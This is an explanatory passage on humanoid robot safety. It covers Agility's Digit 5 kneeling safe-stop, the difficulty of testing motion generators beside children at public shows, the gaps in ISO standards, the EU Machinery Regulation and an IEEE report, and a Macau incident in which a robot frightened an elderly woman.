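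A standing humanoid has to move in order to stop safely. It puts both feet down, lowers its center of mass into a posture that needs no balancing, and only then cuts power. Agility Robotics presented a commercial version of this kind of stop in September 2026 with Digit 5, a humanoid for warehouses and factories. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Digit 5 continuously watches for people with vision-based sensors and responds by moving away, standing still or sitting down. In Agility's promotional video, it drops to its knees when a person comes around a corner. Pras Velagapudi, the company's chief technology officer, said the response depends on the kind of human presence the robot detects.

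This addresses the right problem, but a promotional video does not show how often the robot fails to detect a person or how long it takes to kneel. If the robot in the separation example took 1.5 seconds to reach a safe posture instead of 0.5, the required distance would rise from 2.2 to 4.3 meters. A warehouse robot can start to kneel from an ordinary walk, but a robot performing a spinning kick would first have to land.

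Tangermann describes the kneeling as cowering and found it "oddly reassuring", but other people may be alarmed when a large machine suddenly collapses in front of them. Agility could test this by asking people who meet the robot unexpectedly, since workers who have seen the video already know what it will do.

### Standards and laws

The manager interviewed by China News Weekly said show operators in China have no common standard. It is up to the staff at each show to isolate the stage, set a viewing distance and make sure someone can trigger an emergency stop. He said anyone who can afford a robot can enter the business. The article cites an estimate of about 1 billion yuan for the Chinese robot rental market in 2025 and a forecast of more than 10 billion for 2026. Experts in the article proposed safety assessments before robots enter malls and schools, mandatory incident reports, and common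 rules for training and liability.

The international document closest to the technical problem is ISO 25785-1, on industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability. In mid-2026 it was a committee draft, still open to comments from the committee's experts, and a draft for a wider vote normally follows before publication. According to ISO, it applies only in workplaces that prohibit or restrict public access. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are controlled solely by an operator, so a remotely driven show robot could fall outside it on both grounds. Exoskeletons and rehabilitation robots are also excluded. A planned second part will cover how companies integrate these robots into particular workplaces.

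ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots and the installations around them. Its methods for keeping people at a distance or limiting contact would be useful at a show, but it was written for industrial settings, and more for manipulators than for machines that may fall over. For mobile robots outside industry, ISO points to ISO 13482. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including mobile servants and devices that physically assist people. Its revision broadens the scope to service robots, a category that better fits a humanoid in a mall.

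The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive, applies from January 20, 2027. Unlike a voluntary standard, it is binding on companies that sell machines in the EU, but it does not apply to a show in Urumqi. It requires an outside body to assess certain safety functions that use machine learning with self-evolving behavior. A motion generator that makes a robot dance is not normally a safety function. A learned system that detects children and stops the robot is a safety function, but it may not need outside assessment if its model stops changing after training, because such a model might not count as self-evolving.

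The humanoid study group of the engineering association IEEE published a report in 2025 on the standards that humanoids still lack. It organized the work on these standards around classifying humanoids, measuring their stability and governing their interaction with people. The report is a plan for future standards, so a manufacturer cannot certify a robot against it.

| Document | Status | Public shows | Specific test of generated motion | Legibility or comfort |
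|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft in mid-2026 | Excluded | None in its published scope | None in its published scope |
| ISO 10218 | Revised in 2025 | Outside its industrial scope | None | No test of either |
| ISO 13482 | 2014 edition, with a broader revision | Closest fit among the ISO standards | None | Considers stress and people's awareness of the robot |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from January 2027 | Machines sold in the EU | None | Addresses psychological stress and communication of planned actions |
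| IEEE study group report | Published in 2025 | Recommendations only | None | Treats interaction as an area for new standards |

Testing a generator directly would be difficult. If a laboratory sampled 3,000 motions beside a child-sized dummy and saw no contact, it could be 95% confident that the true contact rate was below about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a show with 50 motions could still produce a contact every 20 performances. The estimate would apply only to the dummy positions tested, and further preference training would change the generator and require new tests. Certifying the filter and the safe stop is more practical, provided they work whatever motion the generator produces. Those tests should include deliberately dangerous reference motions and a simulated child that moves unpredictably.

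The EU regulation comes closest to requiring legibility. Where relevant, manufacturers must adapt machines with self-evolving behavior and varying levels of autonomy to communicate their planned actions to operators in an understandable way. But the boy in Urumqi was a spectator. The regulation also doesn't set a legibility score, and its provision on psychological stress doesn't specify a comfortable distance or speed.

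A robot can harm someone by frightening them, even without contact. In early 2026, a Unitree robot in Macau frightened an elderly woman so badly that she went to the hospital, according to NDTV. TVB News reports that the case led a Hong Kong lawmaker to ask whether developers should have to keep records of their algorithms' decisions. The government replied that it would monitor the technology and still had to work out which areas needed regulation.
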